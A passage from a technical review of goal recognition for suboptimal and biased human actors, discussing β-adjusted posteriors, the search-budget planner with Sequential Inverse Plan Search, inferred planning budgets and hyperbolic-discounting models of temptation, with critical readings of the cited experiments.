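Le, Singh and Miller (2021) provide the most direct test in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*. They asked 30 people to steer a vehicle across grid maps to a given goal. In the first round, people simply went to the goal. In the second and third, they tried to mislead an observer about where they were going, and in the third they also knew that the observer would use their eye movements. Le and colleagues compared several methods, including the exponential formula with β fixed at 1 and the self-adjusting version with γ = 1.

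| Round | True goal's average probability, fixed β | Same, self-adjusting β |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Deceptive route | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Deceptive route and gaze | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The self-adjusting version did slightly worse in every round. In a second study, with 40 people playing the board game Ticket to Ride, the two versions did equally well. The adjustment also did not help the recogniser settle on the right goal any earlier, as expected given that it leaves the ranking unchanged.

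Average probability gives a method little credit for avoiding overconfidence. If the actor on the zigzag is heading for the first goal, the average probability of that goal over the five points is 0.46 with the Ramírez and Geffner formula at β = 1 and 0.47 with the self-adjusting one. The average log loss, however, falls from 2.43 to 0.98, because the original formula twice gives the true goal a probability of 0.02 or less. Le and colleagues did not report log loss, but they did report the area under the precision–recall curve, which should improve if a recogniser's confident predictions are more often right. It was almost unchanged in the honest round (0.829 with fixed β, 0.831 with adjustment) and fell in both deceptive ones, from 0.319 to 0.292 and from 0.427 to 0.398. These data therefore show no sign that the adjustment identified the predictions that were more likely to be wrong.

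Le and colleagues explain the result by saying that β "cannot increase the probability of the real goal". This is a little too strong, since flattening the posterior does raise the probability of a true goal that was far behind, although it cannot move that goal into first place. These participants were also misleading an observer on purpose, which is different from being biased, so the study provides little evidence about people who simply plan badly.

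There seems to be no newer test of the formula. Rosa and colleagues cite the 2021 extension as the account of irrational behaviour in goal recognition but do not evaluate it. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, by Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), uses the exponential formula without the self-adjusting β, and states that when behaviour is non-rational, goal recognition is "only able to flag the problem". That seems a fair description of what the method can do, given that Masters is its first author.

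### Choosing γ and estimating β

Masters and Sardina give no rule for choosing γ, but it is easier to judge a value by its effect on a decision. Suppose an assistant gains 1 by helping with the right goal, loses 2 by helping with the wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by waiting. It should help only when some goal's probability is above two thirds. On the looping path, an assistant with γ = 2 stops offering help after the first loop. With γ = 1, it continues until the third loop, when the leading goal's probability falls to 0.60. With β fixed at 1, it never stops. The best setting depends on how often people who wander like this want the goal they first seemed to be heading for. Estimating that requires records of behaviour with known goals.

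One could use such records to estimate β for each person. Masters and Sardina suggest a simple version, which uses the rationality measure from one episode to predict how efficient the same actor will be in the next. A statistical estimate needs a fair amount of data. If a person repeatedly chooses between two options whose costs differ by 1, and takes the lower-cost one 73% of the time, this corresponds to β = 1, but after 40 such choices the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.3 to 1.7.

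When the goal is unknown, a recogniser can infer β and the goal together, as Lu and colleagues do for pedestrians. The self-adjusting formula approximates something close to this, since wasted effort is evidence that β is low. Suppose that β in the loop example is either 0.1 or 1, with equal probability, and that we use the Ramírez and Geffner likelihood. The first goal's probability is 0.586 on the first visit. One loop almost rules out β = 1, and the probability falls to 0.466. It then rises slowly to 0.482, as it did before, because 0.1 is the lowest value of β available. The set of possible values therefore needs to include some very small ones.

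In models that score one action at a time, β can also affect the ranking. Suppose an actor makes two moves, each with one alternative. For goal A, the first move is worse than its alternative by 1 and the second is better by 5. For goal B, neither move matters. The likelihood under B is 0.25 whatever β is, while under A it is 0.35 at β = 0.5 and 0.05 at β = 3. So the actor probably wants A if they are careless (low β) and B if they are careful (high β). A good estimate of β can therefore correct the inferred goal, but only if the actor's mistakes are random.

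Recent work on learning rewards uses several ways of setting β:

- *One value per person, fixed in advance.* *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a baseline that sets β from each demonstrator's declared level of suboptimality.
- *Separate values for planning and execution.* *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) has one β for how well people choose a strategy and another for how closely they carry it out, so a shaky walk along a good route need not count as a bad choice of route.
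- *Separate values for different features of the task.* *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assigns a high β to features that the robot has asked a person to attend to and a low β to the rest. It tunes the two values on simulated feedback.
- *A value adjusted for expected bias.* *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes β so that judgements likely to reflect a cognitive bias count for less when a language model learns from people's preferences.

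The more specific these values are, the closer they come to describing a bias, but what they can express is limited. Suppose a walker passes 20 junctions, and at each one the worse option costs 1 more. She chooses correctly at 18 of them and always goes wrong at the same two, where she can smell a bakery. The best single β is ln 9, or about 2.2, which predicts a 10% chance of error at every junction. That is too high for the 18 junctions and far too low for the other two. Giving the bakery junctions their own β would help, but even a β of zero predicts only a 50% chance of the mistake she makes every time.

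### When a flat answer is the right one

A flat posterior is appropriate when the actor's wasted actions give no evidence about the goal, for example because the actor is drunk, lost or exploring, or wants something that is not on the list. It is also useful when there is a safe way to act under uncertainty. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) treats β as a measure of how far to trust the model of the person, rather than how rational the person is. If someone swerves around a spill that the robot cannot detect, the person is behaving sensibly and the model is wrong, but the robot should still give them more room. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) treats β the same way but uses only two values. The high one is always 1, and the designer chooses the low one according to how wide a range of movements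 the robot should guard against.

A low rationality measure can also reasonably be used in security, to prompt a person to take a closer look. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed 30 people videos of simulated agents and found that loitering stayed suspicious for longer than deceptive or ambiguous behaviour did. This is evidence about human observers, who may suspect someone harmless. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) presents another observer model, which ties β to how well the latest observation fits what the observer expected, to imitate confirmation bias. A recogniser that aims to be right about the actor should not copy this bias.

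When a person needs help, assigning similar probabilities to all their possible goals is often a poor answer. Treger and Kaminka (2021) point out in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* that people often identify a goal quickly and correctly from movement that is far from optimal. They attribute this to observers matching what they see to plans they already know. For example, someone who has watched a friend stop at the same bakery every week on her way to the grocery doesn't become less sure of where she is going when she stops there again.

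## Modelling actors with limited effort to plan

The recogniser needs a planner model in which an actor in the key-and-gem maze can want the blue gem and still waste its key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built such a model in 2020. Their actor searches for a plan until a limited budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again from wherever it ends up. This procedure produces mistakes without the modeller having to list them in advance.

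### The search-budget model

If the actor's plan covers its current state, the actor takes the next planned action and does no further planning. If the plan has run out or does not cover the current state, the actor draws a new budget η. It searches until it finds the goal or has examined η states, then extends its plan with the path to the last state it examined.

The budget follows a negative binomial distribution. One can picture an actor that, after examining each state, carries on with probability q and otherwise feels an urge to stop. It gives up at the r-th urge, and η is the number of times it carried on. With r = 2,

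P(η = k) = (k + 1) · q^k · (1 − q)²,

and for any r the average budget is r · q / (1 − q). The main experiments used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average of 38 states. The most likely budgets are then 18 and 19, about 4% are 5 or less, and about 3% are over 100.

The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of states it has found but not yet examined. Each state s has an estimated total cost f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g), where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s, g) is a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest total next. The noisy version chooses at random, with

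P(examine s next) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ).

| Parameter | Meaning | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| r | Urges to stop before the actor gives up | Longer searches, and fewer very short ones |
| q | Chance of carrying on after each state | Longer searches |
| γ | Randomness of the search (unrelated to the γ in Masters and Sardina's formula) | The actor more often explores unpromising states |
| h | What looks like progress to the actor | Not a number; a different h makes different mistakes attractive |

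At the usual γ of 0.1, a state is about 22,000 times as likely to come next as one that looks 1 step worse. When every action costs 1, the noise therefore does little more than break ties, and most mistakes come from the budget and the heuristic together. For example, if the heuristic measures the distance to the gem and ignores locked doors, a position just behind the near door looks promising, and a short search ends before reaching the second locked door.

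The heuristic also guides a short-sighted actor towards its goal. Some earlier models gave no value to anything beyond a fixed number of steps, so in a maze where the only reward is the gem, an actor in these models would have no reason to prefer one corridor to another until the gem came within range.

One reviewer objected that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had picked the negative binomial for its shape, without saying what a "failure" means in planning. The objection seems fair, since they offer no evidence that people's searches end this way. The reviewer also worried that the altered A* could loop forever, but the budget prevents this.

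### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Computing the exact posterior would require summing over every search the actor might have made for every goal, and there are too many to enumerate. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) approximates this sum with a set of weighted hypotheses, called particles. Each particle consists of a goal, the plan so far and a simulated path.

1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior.
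2. When an observation arrives, move every particle forward one step. A particle whose plan already covers the step follows that plan. Only a particle whose plan has run out draws a budget and searches.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given where the particle has put the actor.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, resample: draw a new population in proportion to the weights, so that copies of good hypotheses replace bad ones.
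5. After resampling, try to revise each particle. Either propose a new goal, favouring goals that look close to the actor's present position, or return to roughly where the particle's path left the observed one and plan again from there. Accept or reject the revision by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard test that keeps such changes from distorting the posterior.

A goal's probability is its share of the total weight. Step 2 saves most of the computation because the recogniser doesn't have to find a new plan for every goal after every observation.

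Step 3 penalizes wrong predictions heavily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed that observed positions have a standard deviation of a quarter of a cell, so a particle that is one cell off has its weight divided by about 3,000. The model can't treat a stray step as an error in execution, because its actor always carries out the planned action. One wrong prediction can nearly eliminate a particle, and a goal can disappear from the population because its few particles happened to draw the wrong plans. Step 5 allows such a goal to return.

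### A failed plan, step by step

In one example, the actor's possible goals are a red, a blue and a yellow gem, and the recogniser starts with 30 particles for each. The actor first picks up a key. This action is consistent with particles for all three gems, so the goal remains uncertain.

The actor then walks past the door to the red gem. In most particles whose goal is the red gem, the simulated actor would have gone through the door, so the simulated path diverges from the observed one and the particle's weight falls sharply. Resampling replaces these particles with copies of the others.

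The actor would need to collect two more keys from the bottom of the maze to reach the blue gem. At step 19 it ignores those keys and turns towards the first of the blue gem's doors. Few efficient plans for any goal would include this turn. But a particle with the blue gem as its goal and only a short search behind its plan would lead straight to that door, because positions beyond the door look close to the gem. These particles gain weight, and blue becomes the most probable goal before the actor has done anything irreversible. If resampling had already removed blue, step 5 could now restore it, since the actor is close to the blue gem.

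At step 21 the actor opens the door and uses up its key. It can no longer reach any of the gems, but the recogniser still rates blue as the most likely goal, because a particle's plan only has to explain what the actor has done so far and does not have to succeed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two other recognisers on the same path. One, a version of the standard cost-difference method, did not raise its probability for blue at step 19, and after step 21 it gave all three gems equal probability, although it had earlier ruled out red. The other assumed a Boltzmann-rational actor and wrongly favoured red to the end. On a second failed path, where the yellow gem remained within reach, the cost-difference method switched to yellow.

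The cost-based method also recovered slowly when an actor merely backtracked. In one maze, the actor first went the wrong way for the blue gem, and the method assigned too high a probability to the yellow one. After the actor turned round, the method kept blue's probability low for several steps because it still counted the wasted steps against blue.

### Accuracy and computing cost

These examples were hand-picked. The larger tests covered four domains: a taxi carrying a passenger (3 goals), the gem mazes (3 goals), an actor stacking lettered blocks to spell a word (Block Words, 5 goals), and an intruder attacking computer servers (20 goals). The number of possible states ranged from 125 for the taxi to about 10³⁰ for the intruder.

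The main comparison was with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which here means inverse planning with a Boltzmann-rational planner model. The domains usually had too many states to compute all the values this method needs. A version that sampled 250,000 states at random stayed at chance in the mazes and the intrusion domain. An "oracle" version sampled only states that appeared on the test paths, which a real recogniser could not know in advance. The appendix adds a comparison with the cost-based method.

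The table gives results on suboptimal paths after three-quarters of each path.

| Domain | True goal ranked first: SIPS | Oracle Boltzmann | Cost-based | True goal's average probability: SIPS | Oracle Boltzmann | Cost-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Gem mazes | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Block Words | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
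| Intrusion | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The cost-based method ranked the true goal first most often in every domain, even though the search-budget model had generated the paths. Some of this lead may come from ties. A quarter of the way through the taxi paths, the cost-based method scored 1.00 for ranking the true goal first but gave that goal a probability of only 0.33. With three possible goals, a probability of 0.33 can rank first only if all three are tied. SIPS gave the true goal a higher average probability than the cost-based method in two domains and a lower one in two.

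Even so, exact inference with the correct planner model should, on average, rank the true goal first at least as often as any other method. Where SIPS fell clearly short, its approximation is the likely reason. These runs used only 10 particles per goal and left out step 5, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found hard to tune and sometimes slow. They say this step is necessary for failed plans, the algorithm's most distinctive case, so the accuracy and speed figures are for an incomplete version of the algorithm. Most of the domains did not allow irreversible failure anyway.

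The cost-based method took between 3 and 12 times as long per step as SIPS on these paths. In the intrusion domain, SIPS averaged 27 seconds and the cost-based method averaged 330 seconds. The cost-based method is slow there because it finds a new plan for each of the 20 goals after every observation.

The comparison with the Boltzmann model is less informative than it looks. The oracle version often ranked the true goal first but gave it a low probability, largely because of its settings. The only reward was at the goal, each step of delay reduced it by 10%, and β was 1. For a goal 20 steps away, a step towards it was only about 2% more likely than a step back, so almost any path would leave the goal uncertain. A Boltzmann model with a higher β or a fixed cost per step might have done considerably better.

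### Does the recogniser need the actor's own algorithm?

The reviewers objected mainly that the first version of these tests was circular, because the same planner with the same parameters generated and interpreted the paths. One asked what would happen if the actor searched depth-first, following one line of thought to its end, while the recogniser assumed a breadth-first search. Another pointed out that people may have limits the model lacks, such as how many options they can hold in memory. The conference accepted the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provided that they acknowledged this limitation.

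They responded by testing SIPS on actors that differed from its planner model. SIPS always modelled actors with r = 2, q = 0.95 and γ = 0.1. The figures show how often SIPS ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path.

| Actor | Gem mazes | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recogniser assumes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Smaller budget (q = 0.8, average 8 states) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Larger budget (r = 4, average 76 states) | 0.73 | 0.90 |
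| Noisier search (γ = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cruder heuristic | not tested | 0.43 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Since some actors' goals are harder to infer than others', the appendix also compares recognisers with different assumptions on the same kind of actor. For maze actors with q = 0.8, assuming the correct value of q raised accuracy from 0.53 to 0.73. For actors with q = 0.9, however, the recogniser scored 0.63 when it assumed the correct value and 0.77 when it wrongly assumed 0.8. Chance probably explains much of this. The appendix includes the fully matched setting in Block Words in several comparisons, and its scores range from 0.77 to 0.87, so differences of 0.1 mean little.

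The heuristic mattered more. Most Block Words actors used one that estimates how many actions remain. When the recogniser assumed a cruder heuristic that counts only the parts of the goal not yet achieved, its accuracy on those actors fell from 0.77 to 0.33. Guessing would give 0.20. Actors that did use the cruder heuristic behaved so erratically that even the correct model reached only 0.37.

The recogniser does not seem to need the actor's exact budget, but it does need a reasonable idea of what looks like progress to the actor. For people, this may be harder to know than the budget. The tests also don't fully answer the reviewers, because the simulated actors all used some form of A*, planned optimally or were Boltzmann-rational. None had a memory limit or searched depth-first.

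### Plans from five people

The last row of the table comes from five pilot participants at MIT. For each plan, they received a goal and chose actions one at a time from a list. They worked through five mazes with three goals each and three Block Words problems with five goals each, which gave 30 plans per person and 75 per domain.

Accuracies of 0.79 for the mazes and 0.73 for Block Words are well above chance, but we cannot conclude much more than that from five people. If we treat each person as one data point and assume they differed only by chance, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.66 to 0.92 for the mazes and 0.59 to 0.87 for Block Words. Real differences between people would widen these intervals. The participants also came from one university and solved the same eight problems.

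Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report no other recogniser's accuracy on these plans. This is the main gap, and a larger sample would not have fixed it. SIPS may have done well because people plan as the model assumes, or because their plans were nearly optimal and any sensible method would have worked. A reviewer asked how often the participants backtracked or made mistakes, but the published paper gives no count. The appendix describes recording each plan once the participant had achieved the goal, so the data may contain no failed plans. Larger collections of human behaviour now allow a better test.

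### Mistaken goals and slips

People also slip while carrying out a good plan, or plan well for a slightly wrong goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added both kinds of mistake to the search-budget model. At each step, the actor has a small probability of taking a random action instead of the planned one. It also has a small probability of confusing its goal with a similar one, or of correcting an earlier confusion. An actor that means to spell "pear" might build "paer" for a while before noticing.

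How long a mistake lasts helps distinguish a slip from a failure to plan. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may have made a slip. If they turn back only at the bus stop, they probably failed to plan.

Alanqary and colleagues tested the model on human observers, so their results concern how people interpret mistakes, not how people make them. A 2020 pilot by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had similar results. Over ten maze paths, the probabilities from SIPS correlated with observers' judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the oracle Boltzmann model. The pilot was very small, with eight observers according to the main text and five according to the appendix.

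The 2021 study used 16 designed paths in each of two domains, some optimal and others containing particular kinds of mistake. After excluding a few participants, Alanqary and colleagues analysed the judgements of 18 people who watched the mazes and 27 who watched Block Words. The full model's probabilities correlated with the average judgements at 0.87 and 0.86, more strongly than those of any of the simpler models.

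Two examples show where the difference arises. In one maze, the actor used its key on the first of two doors on the way to the red gem. Observers' and the full model's inferences settled on red, but the Boltzmann model's shifted towards yellow, the only gem still reachable without a key. In Block Words, once the actor had built "paer", observers' and the full model's inferences favoured "pear", while the Boltzmann model's favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away.

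The full model's advantage depended on the kind of mistake. For slips in the mazes, the Boltzmann model and a version without limited planning both did slightly better than the full model. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the actors had to undo only one or two actions. Modelling limited planning matters most when a mistake is long or irreversible, and these mistakes are also the hardest to explain as noise.

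The fitted parameters should not be read as facts about human actors. Alanqary and colleagues chose them to maximise agreement with the same judgements they used to compare the models, although the full model also did best under most other settings. The best goal-confusion rate in Block Words was 0.2 per step. At that rate, after several steps an actor would be about as likely to be pursuing a misspelling as the real word, which is implausible for someone spelling "pear". The Boltzmann model's best β in the mazes was 0.125, the lowest value they tried, so a lower value, meaning a noisier actor, might have fitted better.

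Observers could infer an actor's goal despite a mistake without knowing what kind of mistake it was. When asked afterwards, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the mazes and 70% in Block Words, but they correctly identified slips in Block Words only 20% of the time.

### Later versions of the algorithm

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a version that no longer commits the actor to a sampled partial plan. At each step, the actor uses a limited search to improve its estimates of how good each action is, then chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule. The model therefore includes both limited planning and random slips, and a single stray step no longer nearly eliminates a hypothesis. The recogniser also does not need a fixed list of candidate goals. For example, when an actor in Block Words puts an "i" on an "n", the recogniser can propose "pink" as the goal.

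*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, from July 2026, still uses SIPS, but its social-learning model assigns one particle to every combination of goal and belief instead of drawing them at random. This avoids losing a goal through unlucky sampling and is practical when there are few combinations. However, the model drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below 0.1, which could be a problem if a later mistake makes that goal likely again.

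In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) extends inverse planning to goals that are short computer programs, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A vision-language model proposes the programs, and a robot planner scores how reasonable a person's demonstration would be if each program were the goal. The robot's success rate on new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than with methods that lacked this scoring after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. However, the method models suboptimal plans with Boltzmann noise, so it does not represent an actor that stops searching too soon.

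### Inferring how much an actor plans

The search-budget model needs values for r and q, and people differ in how far they plan. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimated the budget from behaviour. If b is the budget and R the actor's reward function, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | actor) · P(a | s, R, b), summing over all budgets b.

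They fitted the reward function and each actor's distribution of budgets together. This requires a prediction for every budget, but one run supplies them all, because a search to depth 20 first passes through depths 1 to 19.

In their motivating example, an actor prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to it when the route is easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is just as far away but harder to find, and the actor settles for the blue one. A Boltzmann model predicts the same choice in both mazes because its predictions depend only on the true value of each option.

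The first test used five simulated actors who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The method recovered their budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. As in the 2020 experiments, the data came from the same planner that the method assumes, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

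On human data, the gains were much smaller.

| Task | What the budget depended on | Inferred budget | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the colour a speaker means | Players' skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Identify the colour a speaker means | Difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Predict the next chess move | Player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Predict the next chess move | Time allowed | 44.15% | 43.61% |

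In the colour task, a speaker describes one of three colours, and the budget is the number of steps the speaker spends reasoning about the listener. This resembles goal recognition, since the model has to infer what the speaker intends. The data came from 948 games, with about 4,700 rounds set aside for testing, so an advantage of 0.1 percentage points amounts to about five rounds. A model without any reasoning about the listener scored 83.3%. In chess, everyone's goal is to win, so the task was only to predict moves. The comparison model for chess was a search with an adjustable balance between exploring new moves and relying on its current estimates, rather than a Boltzmann-rational model.

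The budgets that Jacob and colleagues inferred rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, all of which should make people think further ahead. The budgets therefore seem to reflect planning effort, but knowing them barely improved the predictions.

### Effort that changes with the situation

Both the 2020 model and the fitted budgets use the same distribution of effort throughout an actor's path or a group of games. People probably think harder about some choices than others. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a chess program that predicts how long a person would think about each position and searches in proportion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) mixes policies that look different numbers of steps ahead, with weights that depend on the current state. Each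 policy uses a learned estimate for anything beyond its horizon, much as A* uses a heuristic.

Timing might also reveal when an actor is planning. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) found that observers relied mainly on an actor's actions but also used the timing of those actions. SIPS does not use pauses as evidence, although its planner model implies that an actor plans a lot at a few moments and very little between them.

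Whether an observer can infer an actor's planning depth depends on the task. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated actors who paid to reveal rewards in a branching tree and then chose a path through it. The actors planned one, two or three steps ahead. In a tree two levels deep, all three behaved alike, and even exact inference with the correct planner model did no better than chance at telling them apart. In a tree five levels deep, the same method identified the correct planning depth in 69% of simulated datasets, compared with 33% by chance.

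Uncertainty about planning depth can also make it harder to learn what an actor wants. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, showed that more reward functions fit the same behaviour when the actors' horizons are unknown. If every horizon leads to the same behaviour in a task, a goal recogniser doesn't need to know which is correct for that task. However, an estimate of the horizon from an easy task can be misleading in a harder one. An actor who never makes a mistake in a simple maze may plan 3 steps ahead or 30, and the difference will matter in a maze where the actor can waste keys.

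## Modelling impatience and attachment to past costs

Some actors would still go wrong even if they planned further ahead. The walker who gives in to a cake on her way to the grocery knows everything on the street, but the cake seems more valuable to her as she gets closer. To predict her behaviour, a recogniser needs a planner model in which the value of an option depends on how soon its rewards and costs arrive. For some people, that value also depends on how much they have already spent.

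### Hyperbolic discounting

An actor who discounts exponentially reduces a reward by the same percentage for every step of delay. In hyperbolic discounting, the usual model of impatience, the reduction is steep at first and then levels off:

value = reward / (1 + k × delay).

The number k sets how impatient the actor is. At k = 1, delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its value, while delaying a reward from 10 steps away to 11 lowers its value by only 8%.

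In an invented example with k = 1, a doughnut shop with a reward of 10 lies 7 steps from the actor's home, and a café with a reward of 20 lies 10 steps away on the same road. The road forks one step before the shop.

| Position | Value of the shop | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 10 / 8 = 1.25 | 20 / 11 = 1.82 |
| Two steps from the shop | 10 / 3 = 3.33 | 20 / 6 = 3.33 |
| Fork | 10 / 2 = 5 | 20 / 5 = 4 |

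The actor sets off for the café but changes her mind at the fork. An exponential discounter would not do this. The café is always three steps farther away than the shop, so the ratio of their exponentially discounted values stays the same all along the road.

Her choice at home depends on whether she foresees the change. A *naive* actor does not, so she takes the road. A *sophisticated* actor knows that the road will lead her to the shop, which is worth only 1.25 to her now. She prefers a 12-step route to the café, which avoids the shop and is worth 20 / 13 = 1.54. The two actors have the same rewards and k, and differ only in how they predict their own later choices.

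If the goal is the only reward and walking carries no penalty, the shortest route is best at any discount rate k. Adding k to a recogniser therefore helps little unless the recogniser also represents the temptations along the way.

### The goal intended and the goal reached

Suppose a recogniser starts with equal priors and infers which place the actor preferred when she left home. An actor who prefers the café has the rewards above. For one who prefers the shop, the rewards are swapped, and every planner model favours heading for the shop. At home and at the fork, actors have a 95% chance of choosing the option their planner model favours. The table gives the posterior probability that the actor intended to go to the café. The last column uses the equally weighted average of the three models' likelihoods.

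| Observed path | Unbiased | Naive | Sophisticated | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, then shop | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Road, then café | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Sets off on the long route | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The unbiased recogniser treats a walk to the shop as strong evidence that the actor wanted a doughnut all along. Under the naive model, the walk is not evidence of what the actor wanted, since people with either preference end up there. The long route is wasteful for both goals, so the unbiased recogniser can infer nothing from its first steps, while the sophisticated model explains them as an attempt to avoid temptation.

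Each biased model also gives a strange answer in the second row. The sophisticated model treats someone who walks straight to the café as a doughnut lover who made a mistake at the fork, because it fixes k at 1 and assumes that a café lover would have avoided the road. A real recogniser should allow for people who are less impatient or who like the café more. Even the crude average gives a sensible answer for all three paths.

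The inference also depends on the layout of the streets. Suppose the doughnut shop has a second branch 6 steps from home in the other direction. Someone who wanted a doughnut from the start would go there, so an actor who takes the road and ends up at the farther shop was probably heading for the café. If actors who slip at home are equally likely to choose either of the two other options, the averaged posterior for the café rises from 0.27 to 0.93.

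A naive actor's intended goal can differ from where she ends up. While she is on the road, and before the second branch exists, the naive model gives each intention a probability of 0.50 but gives 0.95 to her ending up at the shop. A robot that needs to stay out of her way should use the probability of where she will end up. An assistant meant to help her do what she set out to do needs the probabilities of her intentions, and could suggest the longer route before she reaches the fork. If test data record only where people ended up, a correct inference about a naive actor's intention would be scored as an error if she ended up elsewhere.

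### Inferring preferences and biases together

The café example simplifies a scenario from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016). The original map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at close range even when another restaurant is the better choice overall.

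The actor in this model chooses by the Boltzmann rule, applied to discounted values. The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in how they count delays when imagining later choices. A naive actor keeps counting from the present, so she expects her later self to rank the options as she does now. A sophisticated actor restarts the count at zero for each later choice, as she will when she actually makes it.

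The recogniser can infer the actor's type, so it does not need to be specified in advance. Evans and colleagues defined an actor by five unknowns: the rewards, the beliefs about which restaurants are open, the type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated), k, and the noise in the choices. They gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range and used Bayes' rule to find the joint posterior from the observed path.

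For an actor who heads for the café but turns in at the farther doughnut shop, the posterior favours two explanations: either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the café slightly more than doughnuts. The range of preferences that fits the naive explanation is narrow. In the invented case, with the second branch open and k = 1, a naive actor makes this walk only if the café's reward is between about 15.7 and 25. Below that range she would go to the nearer branch, and above it she would resist at the fork. A sophisticated actor takes the long route only if the reward is between about 18.6 and 25, since at higher values she could trust herself to resist on the road.

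Observing several episodes can reveal a preference that counting choices would miss. In one test, the actor ate at the doughnut chain twice and took a long way round to eat at the café once. The model with time inconsistency assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. This probability rose when Evans and colleagues changed the prior to make very noisy choices less likely. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

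Allowing for a bias sometimes changes the inferred preferences only slightly. In slides by Evans and colleagues, someone promises to comment on a friend's paper and then puts it off every day until it is too late. An efficient planner would either do the work promptly or never promise, so a model that assumes efficient planning infers that the person cares little about helping and chooses very noisily. A model that allows for naive discounting estimates a higher value for helping, because impatience explains some of the delay, but the estimate is still low.

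### Comparison with human judgements

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same paths. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier episodes suggesting that the actor liked the café, followed by either the naive or the sophisticated path. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The explanation that the actor gave in to temptation, or avoided it, received the highest rating.

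The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and let people write their own explanations, with 31 people judging the naive path and 40 the sophisticated one. People now offered temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as the actor not knowing about the nearer branch or liking the farther one better. The model also ranked temptation below these explanations, because a tempted actor takes these paths only for a narrow range of rewards. Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agreed on the three leading categories, but this is weak support because the only other category was "other".

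In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and 54% of them concluded that the actor preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but the match is weak evidence that the model reasons as people do. A 95% interval for 54% of 50 people runs from about 40% to 68%, so the result is compatible with an even split. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, which is roughly one standard error. Also, 0.59 is a degree of belief and 54% is a share of participants, so if every participant had held the model's belief and picked the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen the café. The result does suggest that many people don't simply assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

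All three experiments studied human observers, so they show that people find temptation a natural explanation of these paths, but not that real walkers behave this way or that the model recovers what walkers want. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard than human judgement.

Explaining behaviour by the wrong bias can be as misleading as ignoring bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives the example of a student who underestimates the work a paper requires. The student starts a month early, expects the paper to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A recogniser that could explain this only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

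### Present bias and sunk costs on a graph

Impatience also makes effort seem greater when it is due now. People may also persist with something because of what they have already spent on it, which economists call the sunk-cost effect. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) combines both biases in one planner model.

The actor moves through a graph from a start to a target with reward R, and each step has a cost. Two numbers describe the biases.

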